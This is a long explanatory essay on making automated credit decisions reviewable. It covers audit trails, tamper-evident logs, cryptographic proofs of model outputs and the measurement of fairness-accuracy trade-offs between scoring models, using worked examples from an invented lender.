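Replaying a decision perfectly does not show that the lender chose a suitable model or that its employees followed the procedure. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a broader standard, reviewability, which requires an organisation to keep the technical and organisational records that others need to assess the whole process, from the first idea for the system to the consequences of its decisions.

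Cobbe and colleagues take the approach from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. A court generally asks whether the official followed a proper process, considered the relevant facts and ignored irrelevant ones, and doesn't substitute its own view of the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this method because someone can often review a process without understanding how the model works internally. For example, an auditor can ask why a lender included time in the current job as a feature without knowing how the scorecard weighs it. Cobbe and colleagues don't want to impose public-sector standards on private companies.

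Their framework has four stages. Commissioning covers the purpose of the system, the impact assessment and any purchase from a supplier. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making includes deployment, daily use and consequences, and investigation covers audits and disclosures to outsiders. The record of application 48213 belongs almost entirely to the third stage. It refers to scorecard 3.2, but someone investigating a complaint of unfair treatment would also need the earlier documents on why the lender built that scorecard and which alternatives it rejected.

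Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs" in daily use, because working practice tends to drift from the manual. The lender's manual may require reviewers to read every supporting document. The log can show that R7 had the file open for 14 minutes and opened the bank's letter, but not how carefully R7 read it. Cobbe and colleagues also want a record of what information the system showed the user and how it was presented. An approval means something different if the screen listed three reasons for the low score than if it displayed only the number 605.

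Cobbe and colleagues warn that huge logs endanger privacy and may bury the facts an investigator needs. They want records to be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever asks for an account of the decision. For credit scoring, this probably means keeping one record with several views. The applicant sees the reasons, and the reviewer sees the inputs and the score. The validator can open the full record, and the system logs each time someone does. Cobbe and colleagues argue for their framework but don't test it on a working system.

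*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closer to a design that engineers could build. Its audit trail has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to the training, deployment and monitoring software send out an event whenever something happens. The store layer writes these events to an append-only log. The use layer lets auditors check and filter the log and export parts of it.

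Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the event type, the model, dataset and deployment involved, free-form details, and codes that reveal later edits. Human decisions are events too. An approval records who decided, the reason, the scope and any conditions. A waiver records permission to depart from a normal control, usually for a limited time. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for instance that testing is complete.

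This part carries over to credit with few changes. The invented lender's trail might show that the risk committee approved scorecard 3.2 on 2 September 2025, that the lender deployed it on 4 September, and that it scored application 48213 on 9 September. All three entries carry the same model identifier, so a validator can confirm that the model was approved when it scored the applicant. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before finishing its validation, as US guidance allows, a waiver with an end date keeps the exception visible. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest sector-specific rules for the log, such as requiring an approval before any deployment, which a program could check automatically.

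Other parts don't fit credit scoring. Credit models need records of feature code, cut-offs and policy rules, rather than the prompts and the settings for how varied the answers are that language models need. The core fields omit the applicant, the reasons for refusal and the repayment outcome, so a lender would have to add them. More seriously, the demonstration software logs fingerprints and short previews of requests to protect privacy. Staff can use a fingerprint to confirm that a file they already have is the right one, but they can't recover an applicant's income from it, so a lender still needs to store the actual inputs under stricter access controls.

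*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a similar small library that also records the steps in processing tabular data, which is closer to how credit features are produced. It is meant for a reviewer who has to trace one conclusion back to its evidence. Both projects show that programmers can add such a trail to existing software with little effort. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the trail helps auditors find more errors.

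### Why every scoring attempt belongs in the log

The invented record includes an attempt that scored 597 before the one that scored 605. The best evidence for keeping the earlier attempt, which many people would regard as clutter, comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), a study of consumer lending at a large European bank.

The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only data such as income, liabilities, account history and an external credit score. Its system rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating as often as they liked. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the loans they made and the terms, not on whether borrowers repaid. Managers ranked the officers at least once a week.

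The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One little-used risk management system happened to archive all of them, and the officers generally didn't know about it. From this archive, Berg and colleagues obtained 442,255 attempts on 242,011 applications, entered by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010. The official systems had therefore discarded about 200,000 attempts, or 45% of the total. The deletions also made applicants look better, since 20% of all attempts fell below the cut-off but only 13% of the final ones did.

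On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. This created a natural experiment. If officers re-entered data only to correct typing errors, there would be little reason for the corrections to cluster just below the cut-off, and even less reason for the cluster to move with it.

| Period | Cut-off | Average attempts, first rating at the cut-off | Average attempts, first rating one step worse | 12-month defaults at the cut-off, one or two attempts | 12-month defaults at the cut-off, more than two attempts |
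|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The cluster moved when the cut-off changed. Applications with a first rating of 12 passed under the old rule but failed under the new one, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts per application after the change. Berg and colleagues also used regression discontinuity, which compares applications just on either side of the cut-off, and found a clear jump there in both periods. After controlling for the customer, the loan and the officer, they found that a failed first attempt was associated with roughly 30% more attempts.

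Extra attempts might have been honest corrections, so the researchers checked whether those loans were more likely to default. Loans that had needed more than two attempts did default more often, as the table shows, but the difference was significant only at the cut-off, where a small change to the data could turn a rejection into a loan. Defaults were also higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession, and when they had lowered the customer's recorded costs or liabilities, since leaving out a cost is easier than inventing income. The first rating helped to predict default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. If the later data had been more accurate, the improvement should have helped too.

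In one example from May 2009, an officer entered a €4,000 loan for a customer with €23,000 of liabilities and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step too low to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, which changed the rating to 11. The officer then set the liabilities to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The official record contained only the last version, which showed nothing suspicious.

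The study covers one bank with unusually strong sales pressure during a financial crisis. The researchers never saw the customers' true liabilities, so they could show that manipulation occurred but not which of the 200,000 extra attempts were dishonest, and many surely weren't. The effect was still large enough to matter to shareholders. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

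The decision record therefore needs a separate entry for each scoring attempt, with the time, the person, the values before and after, the score, and any document that supports the change. In the invented record, the income rose by €500 within six minutes and the score rose with it. Only the link to the payslip distinguishes this from what the officer did in May 2009. Counting overrides, which a later section covers, would not have helped that bank, because its officers had no power to override.

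### Making later edits visible

People who would benefit from a different history must not be able to change the log unnoticed. Passwords and permissions stop most employees, but the administrators who run the database can often get around them. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same one is meant to be infeasible. The chain works in three steps:

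1. The system writes the first record in a fixed format, adds an agreed starting value and computes the hash. Suppose it is 7c1e (a real one has 64 characters).
2. The system copies 7c1e into the second record before hashing that one, which gives b209. It copies b209 into the third record, and so on.
3. A checker recomputes all the hashes from the beginning. If someone has lowered the liabilities in the first record, its hash is no longer 7c1e, and it doesn't match the copy in the second record.

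The demonstration software of Ojewale and colleagues works this way. A chain on its own can't reveal every change, though they write that auditors who recompute it can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. If an administrator deletes the last 50 records, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a screen-sharing assistant with a similar log, acknowledges that its checker accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. An administrator with full access could also change an old record and recompute all the hashes after it.

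Outside anchoring makes most tampering with the log detectable. Every night, the lender sends the latest hash and the number of records to a party it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service. An auditor can then compare the log with what that party received. If the lender has since changed or removed any of the records covered, the hashes won't match. The lender can still alter entries made since the last anchor without being detected, which is up to about 330 applications if it receives 10,000 a month.

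To check a single record in a chain, the checker has to work through every later one. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. The lender anchors the root. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the lender hands over the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the anchored one.

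Each level halves the number of hashes, so the proof grows slowly as records are added. A tree of one million records has 20 levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The invented lender would take more than eight years to receive that many applications. A declined applicant or a court could check one record this way without seeing anyone else's data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a tree for public grant decisions, along with consistency proofs, which show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

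Hashing also makes deletion easier. When data protection law requires the lender to erase a file, the lender can delete the record and keep the hash, so the rest of the tree can still be checked. Each record should include a long random number that the lender deletes with the rest of the record. Otherwise someone could guess the contents and confirm the guess by hashing it.

### Proving which model produced a score

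Hashes can reveal changes to a record after the system writes it, but they don't prove that scorecard 3.2 produced the score of 605. An auditor with access to the scorecard can check this by replaying the decision. *zkComposer* (2026) similarly notes that users of an AI service could rerun the calculation themselves if the provider revealed the model's weights. Cryptographic proofs are for models that have to stay secret, such as the one behind the vendor's fraud score.

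In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one model without revealing the model. It then calculates the score and produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. The customer checks the proof without seeing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that this takes a lot of computation because the provider has to translate the calculation into a special kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for, and then account for every intermediate value.

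Proving a simple credit model's predictions already takes only modest computing time. In *Proof-of-Contribution-Based Design for Collaborative Machine Learning on Blockchain* (2023), proving one prediction by a logistic regression took 4.21 seconds on a 16-processor machine, and checking the proof took 3 milliseconds. At that speed, 10,000 applications a month would need about 12 hours of computing. The test did not use credit data, and a scorecard with five features would probably be quicker.

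Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, proved a summary statistic, the difference in approval rates between groups, for 32,768 real US mortgage applications. This took 32 proofs of under four seconds each, about two minutes in total. A similar set of proofs about the model's calibration took around eight minutes. The model was a logistic regression, and the tool they used could not yet handle boosted trees. That seems to be a limit of the tool, since *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites work on proving the predictions of decision trees.

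A lender can also prove how it trained a model. Melissaris and colleagues, two of whom work at JPMorgan, demonstrated this for a 100-tree XGBoost model, using data on about 30,000 credit card customers. The proof took 22 minutes on a fast network and 38 minutes on a slower one, and the prover's and verifier's computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. Because the proof is interactive, it convinces only the party that takes part. It covers only how the model was trained, so the lender would need a separate proof that it used this model on a given applicant.

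Proving a run of a large language model still takes much longer. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing system needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues report nearly 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. None of the four AI vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined sells such proofs as a product.

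Trusted hardware is a faster alternative to proofs. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor, and the processor signs a statement of what software it loaded. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a throughput loss of 2.9% on a busy AI chip and 15.4% when the chip handles one request at a time. However, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Uddin and colleagues note that researchers have broken into such sealed areas. For a scorecard that the lender owns, replaying a sample of decisions against an anchored log seems sufficient and much simpler. Proofs or trusted hardware would be more useful for a vendor's score, if lenders could persuade vendors to provide them.

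None of these methods checks whether the inputs are true. At the European bank, a hash chain would have preserved the officer's false entry of €10,000 in liabilities, and a zero-knowledge proof would have certified that the model calculated the rating correctly from that figure. Uddin and colleagues ran into a less sinister version of this problem when their software treated a special code in the mortgage data as a real number, which distorted the fairness statistic they were trying to prove. They found the error only because it also disrupted the proving. Checking whether entries are true still requires comparing them with payslips, bank statements and the bureau's file.

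These methods also cannot reveal what never reached the log. If the European bank had hashed only the final attempts, an auditor would have found every hash in order even though 200,000 attempts were missing. A lender can reduce this risk by having the scoring system number each attempt and log it before returning a score. It can also compare the log with counts kept by others, such as the number of files the bureau has billed it for. But an employee could still try different incomes in a spreadsheet copy of the scorecard and enter only the one that passes, leaving no trace of the earlier attempts.

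## Measuring what one model gains and another gives up

To judge whether scorecard 3.2 was the right model to use, the lender has to score the same applicants with at least one other model and compare the results. There is rarely a clear winner, because lenders want several things from a credit model and some of them conflict.

### The competing aims

| Aim | Common measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
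| Predictive accuracy | AUC: the chance that a random defaulter gets a riskier score than a random borrower who repays | Counts errors far from the cut-off, which change no decision |
| Profit | Expected gains on repaid loans minus expected losses on defaults | Only as good as the estimates of both amounts |
| Approvals | Approval rate, read with the default rate among approved borrowers | Lowering the cut-off raises it without improving the model |
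| Small differences between groups | Adverse impact ratio: the less-approved group's approval rate divided by the other's | Ignores differences in risk |
| | Difference in approval among those who would repay | Nobody knows which declined applicants would have repaid |
| Explainability | Share of the score, or of decisions, that a readable formula accounts for | Depends heavily on how the share is defined |
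| Stability | Change in all of these on later applicants | The next downturn may not resemble the test period |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranked every defaulter as riskier than every borrower who repaid. AUC depends only on this ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration. Researchers often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A 10% forecast of default has a squared difference of 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if not, so lower scores are better.

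Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, g the lender's gain on a repaid loan and L its loss on a default. The expected profit from approving the applicant is then p × g − (1 − p) × L. Suppose the invented lender gains €250 on a repaid loan and loses €5,000 on a default. It breaks even when repayment is 20 times as likely as default. This corresponds to a default probability of 4.8% and the lender's cut-off of 620. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses a more general formula that also puts a value on declining applicants, so a lender could include the goodwill it loses by refusing a good customer.

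*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, distinguishes three families of measures for differences between groups. The first compares approval rates. The second compares approval rates among people who would repay, and among people who would default. The third compares default rates among people who received the same decision.

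### Two models, the same 10,000 applicants

Suppose 7,000 of the month's applicants belong to group A and 3,000 to group B. If the lender approved everyone, 92% of group A and 88% of group B would repay. The lender tests two models and sets each model's cut-off to approve 6,000 people.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 4,620 (66%) | 4,410 (63%) |
| Approved in group B | 1,380 (46%) | 1,590 (53%) |
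| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Defaults among all approved | 180 (3.0%) | 192 (3.2%) |
| Defaults among approved in group A | 130 (2.8%) | 120 (2.7%) |
| Defaults among approved in group B | 50 (3.6%) | 72 (4.5%) |
| Approval among those who would repay, A and B | 70% and 50% | 67% and 58% |
| Expected profit | €555,000 | €492,000 |

With Model 2, 12 more borrowers default, which costs the lender €60,000. It also forgoes €250 on each of those loans, for a total difference of €63,000. The default rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but profit falls by 11% because the lender earns so little on each loan compared with what it can lose.

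Whether Model 2 is fairer depends on the measure. It roughly halves the gap between groups in approval rates among people who would repay, from 19 points to 9. But the gap in default rates among approved borrowers grows from 0.8 points to 1.8, so approval is a less consistent indicator of risk across groups.

This conflict extends beyond the invented figures. When groups repay at different rates, no useful but imperfect model can satisfy two of the three families of measures at once. Chhun and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 100 applicants, where 80 of the first and 50 of the second would repay. A bank that wants equal approval rates might approve 60 from each group. To equalize error rates, it approves 74 from the first and 50 from the second, and to make its decisions equally reliable, it approves 80 and 40. A lender that reports only one of these measures has chosen a definition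 of fairness, perhaps without noticing.

US practice often treats an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning, so Model 1 would fail and Model 2 would pass. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for this threshold and note that it hardly ever applies where lenders approve about 95% of applicants. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though the lender refuses the second group four times as often.

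### Who swaps in and who swaps out

Most applicants get the same decision from both models. The difference in defaults comes entirely from applicants who get different decisions, whom lenders call swap-ins and swap-outs.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | 4,215 | 1,185 | 156 | 2.9% |
| Approved only by Model 1 (swap-outs) | 405 | 195 | 24 | 4.0% |
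| Approved only by Model 2 (swap-ins) | 195 | 405 | 36 | 6.0% |

By switching to Model 2, the lender would replace 600 loans that have a default rate of 4% with 600 that have a rate of 6%, a difference that is hard to see in the average rates of 3.0% and 3.2%. The first set would have earned the lender €24,000, and the second loses €39,000. The lender should therefore try Model 2 with a slightly higher cut-off before rejecting it. The table also shows that 195 people in group B lose their approval, although the group gains 210 approvals overall. The lender may have to explain to those 195 people why it refused them under a model that it chose partly to help their group.

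Comparing only the swapped applicants also makes the estimate more precise. If the lender treated the two sets of 6,000 approvals as unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the extra defaults would run from 25 fewer to 49 more. With only the two sets of 600 swapped applicants, it runs from 3 fewer to 27 more. That range still includes zero, so Model 2 may not increase defaults, and the lender would need about a year of similar applications to narrow the range to between 8 and 16 a month. The benefit to group B is much more certain, because the intervals for the two adverse impact ratios, 0.67 to 0.73 and 0.81 to 0.87, don't come close to overlapping.

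These intervals assume that the lender knows how everyone repaid. If Model 1 was in use, the lender declined all 600 swap-ins, so their 6% default rate is only a forecast. The best way to check it is to approve some of them at random. If the forecast is right, the lender would lose about €13,000 on a trial with 200 swap-ins and could place the default rate somewhere between 3% and 9%. That is expensive for such a rough estimate, but finding out after switching models would cost much more.

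Other sources of error are easier to overlook. Retraining the same machine-learning model with different random starting values can change the measured gap between groups, so Chhun and colleagues recommend repeating the training and reporting the spread. They also warn about testing many groups. A lender that tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the model treats all of them equally.

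The opposite mistake is to look at too few groups. A model can treat men and women alike overall and still disadvantage women under 25. Yet the French banks and insurers that Chhun and colleagues consulted almost always examined one characteristic at a time. Combining characteristics produces small groups, and finding no significant difference in a small group proves little. With 100 women under 25 and an approval rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A lender should therefore state the smallest difference its test could have detected.

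### When the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group

All these comparisons require the lender to know who is in group B. Most of the French institutions collect only age, gender and place of residence for most purposes, so they can compare age groups but not ethnic groups. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask about ethnicity, so they often infer it.

A common method for estimating a person's group combines their surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2% of group B members and 0.5% of group A members. Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.4 × 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.005), or 73%, that the applicant belongs to group B. This assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true. The lender can then assign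 the applicant to group B, or count them as 0.73 of a member.

Wrong guesses about group membership distort the measured gap, and the direction isn't obvious. Suppose the method places 10% of group A in group B and 20% of group B in group A. If these mistakes are unrelated to credit risk, they make the groups look more alike. Model 1's ratio would appear as 0.79 instead of 0.70, and Model 2's as 0.89 instead of 0.84.

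But addresses also reflect wealth. Members of group A who live in mostly group B neighbourhoods may be poorer than the rest of their group, and the members of group B whom the method misses may be richer. If Model 1 approves 46% of the first set and 66% of the second, its ratio appears to be 0.62, so now the method exaggerates the gap. A lender can't fix this with a standard correction unless it knows which people the method misclassified.

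A US lender can check its method for inferring ethnicity on mortgage applicants, whose ethnicity it collects, although credit card applicants may differ from them. In the EU, inferred ethnicity is likely to count as sensitive data, as declared ethnicity does, so lenders would have to meet the conditions of the AI Act's Article 4a for it too.

### How to build a frontier

Because two models may both be poor choices, lenders and researchers try to find the frontier, the set of options in which one aim cannot be improved without worsening another. A third model with a ratio of 0.80 and a default rate of 3.3% would not be on the frontier, because Model 2 is better on both measures.

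Developers usually train a model to minimise its prediction error. They can instead add a penalty and minimise prediction error + λ × gap, where the gap measures the difference between groups and λ sets its weight. Each value of λ gives a different model, and plotting the models' prediction errors against their gaps traces a curve.

Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, measure the gap between groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If three people in group A have default probabilities of 2%, 4% and 9%, and three in group B have 3%, 6% and 12%, the differences are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, so the distance is 2 percentage points. Penalising this distance brings the groups' scores closer together across their whole range. Lenders often move their cut-offs, so this suits them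 better than a correction designed for one cut-off.

Developers can also use reweighing, which changes how much each past borrower counts in training so that group and outcome are no longer related. In the invented population, 9.2% of people would default overall, 8% in group A and 12% in group B. A defaulter from group A therefore gets a weight of 9.2/8 = 1.15, and one from group B gets 9.2/12 = 0.77. Applying the weights only partly gives models between the original and the fully reweighed one.

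The lender can train hundreds of models with different features and settings and keep the ones that no other model beats. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a case study of mortgage lending, calls a search within one type of model "vertical" and a comparison across types "horizontal". It recommends starting with the horizontal comparison, which takes few resources.

A lender can decide which features to try removing by using the method in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025). The method computes each feature's information value twice, once for how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers and once for how well it separates the groups. The formula divides a feature into ranges and adds up (a − b) × ln(a/b), where a and b are the shares of the two populations in each range. Lenders use the same formula, under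 the name population stability index, to detect shifts in their scores.

Suppose 30% of borrowers who repay and 50% of those who default have been in their job for under a year. The information value of this feature for default is 0.17. If 30% of group A and 40% of group B have been in their job for under a year, its information value for group membership is only 0.04. A postcode category might have values of 0.04 for default and 0.68 for group membership, so removing it would lose little information about default and a lot about group membership. Removing the postcode may not be enough, because several harmless-looking features can together reveal group membership too.

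The lender could keep the model unchanged and use a lower cut-off for group B. This works even if a vendor keeps the model's workings secret, but the lender would openly treat people with the same risk differently because of their group, which may be illegal.

When a lender compares many models, say 500, on one test sample, the best model's result is probably partly due to luck. The lender should measure that model again on applicants not used before.

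The lender also has to decide how much accuracy an alternative model can lose and still count as comparable to the current one. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports several conventions among financial institutions. Some accept an alternative if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, some if it falls within the current model's confidence interval, and some if it at least beats an earlier version of their system. Oddly, the confidence-interval rule lets a lender with a smaller test sample treat more alternatives as comparable, because its interval is wider.

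### What a limited search cannot rule out

Wilms and Heitz show why a lender can't conclude that no better model exists just because a search found nothing better than the current one. They look for the best possible decision rules of any kind, given a fixed set of data about applicants, and prove that these rules apply a separate cut-off for each group to the applicant's true probability of repaying.

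The proof works by swapping the decisions for two applicants. Suppose a rule declines someone in group B with a 97% chance of repaying and approves someone else in group B with a 93% chance. Reversing the two decisions leaves group B's approval rate unchanged but raises the invented lender's expected profit by €210. The lender can keep improving the rule this way until everyone approved in a group is at least as likely to repay as everyone declined, which means the rule applies a cut-off within each group.

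A search over one type of model may never reach these rules. Wilms and Heitz tested an existing algorithm on US census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 5,000 people, tried 100 × 100 pairs of cut-offs on another 40,222, and got a better frontier than the algorithm's. Theirs was better even at the point of highest accuracy, where both groups should have the same cut-off, so the algorithm's poorer result there can't be due to its not using group membership. Someone who had seen only the algorithm's curve would have overestimated how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

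Their own frontier can't settle the legal question either, because it includes rules that use group membership directly. A lender may fall well short of the frontier and still have no lawful way to get closer. The algorithm in the test complicates this further, because it had no access to group membership but still produced results similar to those of separate cut-offs, apparently by using features related to membership.

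The theorem also assumes the applicant data is fixed. If the lender starts collecting data on rent payments, for example, the whole frontier may move. The calculation requires the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group, including people the lender declined.

A lender should look at the swapped applicants before trusting any optimiser, because an optimal rule can look excellent on a chart of profit against fairness and still choose applicants strangely. In one simulation, Wilms and Heitz counted a correct approval as a benefit to the person and a mistaken one as a harm, then tried to equalise the average benefit across groups. Over most of the frontier, the best rule approved people in one group who were less likely to succeed ahead of those in the same group who were more likely to.

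### How steep the trade-off is

Chhun and colleagues report that researchers disagree about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Some regard it as inherent whenever groups differ in risk. Others attribute it to poor data and design choices, and expect that better ones can improve both fairness and accuracy.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) supports the second view. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. It compared approval rates for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group with those for other applicants. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, even though it used no sensitive data. A neural network had a higher AUC (0.792) but a lower adverse impact ratio (0.58).

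Reweighing then raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points (0.011). Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second one that predicts people's group from its output, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume, though the result partly depends on the starting point. A lender that replaced the logistic regression with the debiased model would improve on both measures, but one that already used the neural network would lose some accuracy. The study covers one lender, and the effect of losing 1.1 AUC points may be large or almost zero, depending on how many of the new mistakes are near the cut-off.

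Medina-Olivares and colleagues got more varied results from eight public credit data sets. Their model, findr, adds a neural network to a logistic regression and removes from the network's part anything a linear formula could express. They penalised differences in scores between people aged 25 or under and older people, separately among those who defaulted and those who didn't.

| Data set | Records | AUC, no penalty | AUC, λ = 0.1 | Score variation from the readable part, no penalty |
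|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit Default | 30,000 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 53% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.850 | 0.849 | 40% |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 96% |
| Vehicle Loan | 233,154 | 0.641 | 0.611 | 81% |
| MyHome Loan | 7,000 | 0.616 | 0.611 | 94% |
| Thomas Loan | 1,225 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 98% |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 75% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 95% |

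A light penalty barely reduced AUC on most of the datasets, although the same λ closes the gap by different amounts on different datasets. Stronger penalties could reduce AUC much more. At λ = 1, findr's AUC fell to 0.665 on the Taiwanese data and to 0.513 on the vehicle loans, where it was barely better than chance. The loss also depended on the method. On the vehicle loans, the light penalty lowered an ordinary neural network's AUC from 0.638 to 0.500, which is no better than chance.

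The apparent loss of accuracy also depended on how it was measured. With the light penalty, findr's AUC on the PAKDD data stayed the same and its Brier score improved. Yet forcing the gap on that data close to zero caused one of the largest increases of any data set in log loss, another measure of forecast error.

The two views in the literature seem to describe different situations. A lender whose model is well inside the frontier, as Alcarva's logistic regression was, can become fairer and more accurate at once. A lender already on the frontier has to give up accuracy to become fairer, and closing the last part of the gap may take the largest sacrifice. Lenders can't tell from other people's data sets which situation they are in. They also need to check groups they weren't trying to help, since Chhun and colleagues warn that a correction for gender can worsen differences by age.

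### Who gets an explainable decision

The last column of the table shows another drawback. On the South German data, the readable formula accounts for 96% of the variation in findr's scores, so an applicant who sees the formula's points learns nearly everything that determines the score. On the Taiwanese data, it accounts for 53%. The flexible part is worth having there because it raises the AUC to 0.774, from 0.722 for a plain logistic regression, but staff can no longer explain every decision from the formula. Using the formula alone would change 8% of findr's classifications.

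In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) ask who receives the less explainable decisions. Their hybrid model starts with a scorecard's forecast and adds a correction from gradient boosting. For each person, they divide the scorecard's forecast by the sum of that forecast and the size of the correction. They call a result of at least 0.9 fully interpretable and a result below 0.7 machine-learning-driven.

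The hybrid matched a standard boosting model on the same Taiwanese data, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.775. However, only 6% of people had a fully interpretable forecast, and 65% were in the machine-learning-driven category. The researchers then compared groups using household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda.

| Group | Share with a machine-learning-driven forecast |
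|---|---|
| Urban | 48.2% |
| Rural | 66.4% |
| Secondary education or more | 35.9% |
| Primary education or less | 68.3% |
| Men | 59.5% |
| Women | 59.4% |

If a lender's model behaved like this, rural and less educated applicants would more often get reasons from a separate method such as SHAP rather than from the scorecard itself, and an adverse impact ratio wouldn't measure this difference.

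The survey data don't include loans, however. The model predicted who had a bank account, which depends on the person and on things like the distance to the nearest branch. The formula also produces part of the pattern. With a correction of 3 percentage points, someone whose scorecard forecast is 30% gets a ratio of 0.91 and counts as fully interpretable, while someone with a forecast of 5% gets 0.63 and counts as machine-learning-driven. Groups in which few people have bank accounts will tend to fall into the second category for that reason alone. If the model had predicted who lacks an account, the second person's forecast would have been 95% and their ratio 0.97. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge both properties of the ratio.

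Counting changed decisions, as Medina-Olivares and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the result depends on the cut-off. They count a decision as changed only if the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a 50% chance of default. In the UK data, where 4% of borrowers default, they found no changed decisions, probably because hardly anyone's forecast was that high. The invented lender declines people at 4.8%, so it would have to repeat the count at its own cut-off, and for each group separately.

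## Choosing a model and recording the choice

After comparing Model 1 and Model 2, someone still has to decide how much profit a narrower gap between groups is worth before the lender can choose one. The lender records the reasons for that decision in a trade-off report because a validator or a court may want to know them years later.

The report lists the models the lender compared and the obvious ones it didn't try. Without the second list, a reader who sees two models can't tell whether the developers rejected fifty others or considered no others. The report gives each measure with its uncertainty and separates what the lender observed from what it forecast. It also identifies who loses from each trade-off, because average profit and approval rates don't show who loses a loan. One person is accountable for the choice, and anyone who disagreed can say so in their own words. The lender commits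 to reopening the decision under set conditions.

The report also needs to state the lender's tolerance, which is how much performance the lender will give up to reduce differences between groups, and the date the lender set it. In the example below, the fictional lender already uses Model 1. "Swap-ins" are again the applicants whom only Model 2 would approve.

| Entry | Risk committee, 3 March 2026 |
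|---|---|
| Decision | Keep Model 1 for now. Approve 200 swap-ins at random as a trial, at an expected cost of €13,000 |
| Compared | Models 1 and 2, each approving 6,000 of 10,000 applicants a month |
| Not tried | Model 2 with a higher cut-off (test due in June); rent payments as a new input |
| Tolerance | Up to 5% less expected profit, set on 12 January, before the search |
| Adverse impact ratio | Model 1: 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.73). Model 2: 0.84 (0.81 to 0.87) |
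| Defaults with Model 2 | 12 more a month (3 fewer to 27 more). This is a forecast, as the lender has never lent to the swap-ins |
| Profit with Model 2 | €63,000 a month less, or 11% (€16,000 more to €142,000 less) |
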